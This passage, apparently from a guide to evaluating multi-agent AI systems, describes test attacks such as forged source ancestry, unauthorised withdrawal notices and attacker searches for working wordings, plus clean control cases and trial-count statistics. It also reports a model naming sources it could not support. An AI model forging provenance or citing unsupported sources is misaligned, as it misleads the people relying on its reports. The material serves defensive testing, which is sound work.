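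| Independent report | Adds an interview with the lender that has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 | The probability rises to 0.845 |
| Hand-offs | Sends a claim marked "one source, unchecked" through every agent, along with 30 other claims | The mark arrives attached to the same claim |
| False ancestry | Lists a page that the agent never fetched, then a reworded copy under a new code | The software rejects the first and treats the second as of unknown origin |
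| Withdrawal | Withdraws one root | Every conclusion that needed the root changes, and every conclusion with enough other support stands |
| False withdrawal | Sends a notice from a party with no right to issue it | No conclusion changes, and the log records the attempt |

If ordinary software calculates the probability, the first two results should be exact. If a model calculates it, the tester should set a tolerance, such as 0.01, before the test. A small rise in the second step is not enough, because a system that moves from 0.70 to 0.71 has given the new report almost no weight.

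After a source is withdrawn, the tester should count both the conclusions that should have changed but didn't and those the system wrongly dropped. Counting only the first would give a perfect score to a system that deleted everything. The test should also cover summaries and completed actions, because withdrawing a claim does not reverse an action based on it, such as cancelling a contract.

### Honest cases and fields that nobody uses

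The same danger applies to the other steps. A system that ignores every new report passes the copy test, and one that rejects every message passes the test for false ancestry. Overall accuracy may not expose the problem. In one of the tests by Xiong and colleagues, a method that emptied the returning agent's memory rejected all the outdated information but kept none of the valid information. With Qwen, its overall accuracy was 96.4%, slightly higher than the 94.3% for their own method, which did well at both rejecting outdated information and keeping valid information.

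Each attack should therefore have a clean version that is identical except that it lacks the fault. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built 637 such pairs from records of agents' work. Their checker caught 97% of the planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. For false ancestry, the clean version is a genuine second source that happens to use similar wording.

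A field can also reach the decider without affecting the decision. Of the three memory formats that *MemShift* (2026) compares, only one can record which version of a document an item came from, and it has no rule for what to do when the document changes. Xiong and colleagues cite a test in which a memory system failed to adapt its advice in 78.6% of the cases where it had retrieved the updated evidence.

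The tester can check whether the decider uses a field by changing only that field. If "two independent sources" becomes "one source, copied" and the probability stays the same, the field has no effect. The tester should also remove the field and check that the decider answers "unknown".

That last check matters because a model may guess correctly. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, asked models which record an agent had cited in a simulated banking task. The agent's notes used labels such as "in-3", and a separate table showed which record each label meant. Without the table, Claude Sonnet still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases that required the table. It was right in 22 of them, so scoring only correct answers would have made the table look almost unnecessary.

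### How many trials a claim needs

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials to bring this chance to 5% or less. For a rate of 2%, 0.98¹⁴⁸ is 0.0503 and 0.98¹⁴⁹ is 0.0493, so the tester needs 149 trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
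|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2% takes 236 trials if the tester allows one failure. The tester must choose that number in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence. Small samples leave wide margins of error. When Li and colleagues checked 24 claims that their grading model had labeled false, they disagreed with one label, which is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 1% to 20%.

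Each step and each honest counterpart needs its own 149 trials. For the hand-offs, one trial is a complete pass through all the agents. If each of five agents independently keeps the mark 98% of the time, the mark remains after all five only about 90% of the time.

Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose a tester writes 15 scenarios with ten versions of each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for repeated readings of one document, the 150 trials equal about 150 / (1 + 0.3 × 9), or 41 independent ones. If there are no failures, the results support a failure rate below about 7%, whereas 150 independent trials would support one below about 2%. A tester who runs one prompt 149 times may learn almost nothing about other prompts.

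A tester can sometimes check the software that follows the links in every case up to a certain size. MemTX's developers examined 5.5 million possible states of a small version of their system and found no violations of their rules. Their earlier checks had exposed a fault in which one kind of cancellation failed to reach dependent records.

The trials must also resemble real use. A 2% failure rate on randomly chosen attacks is a poor estimate of how often an attacker will succeed if they can search for one wording that works and reuse it every time. The company should have people search separately for such wordings, add each one they find to the test, and repeat the whole procedure whenever a model or prompt changes.
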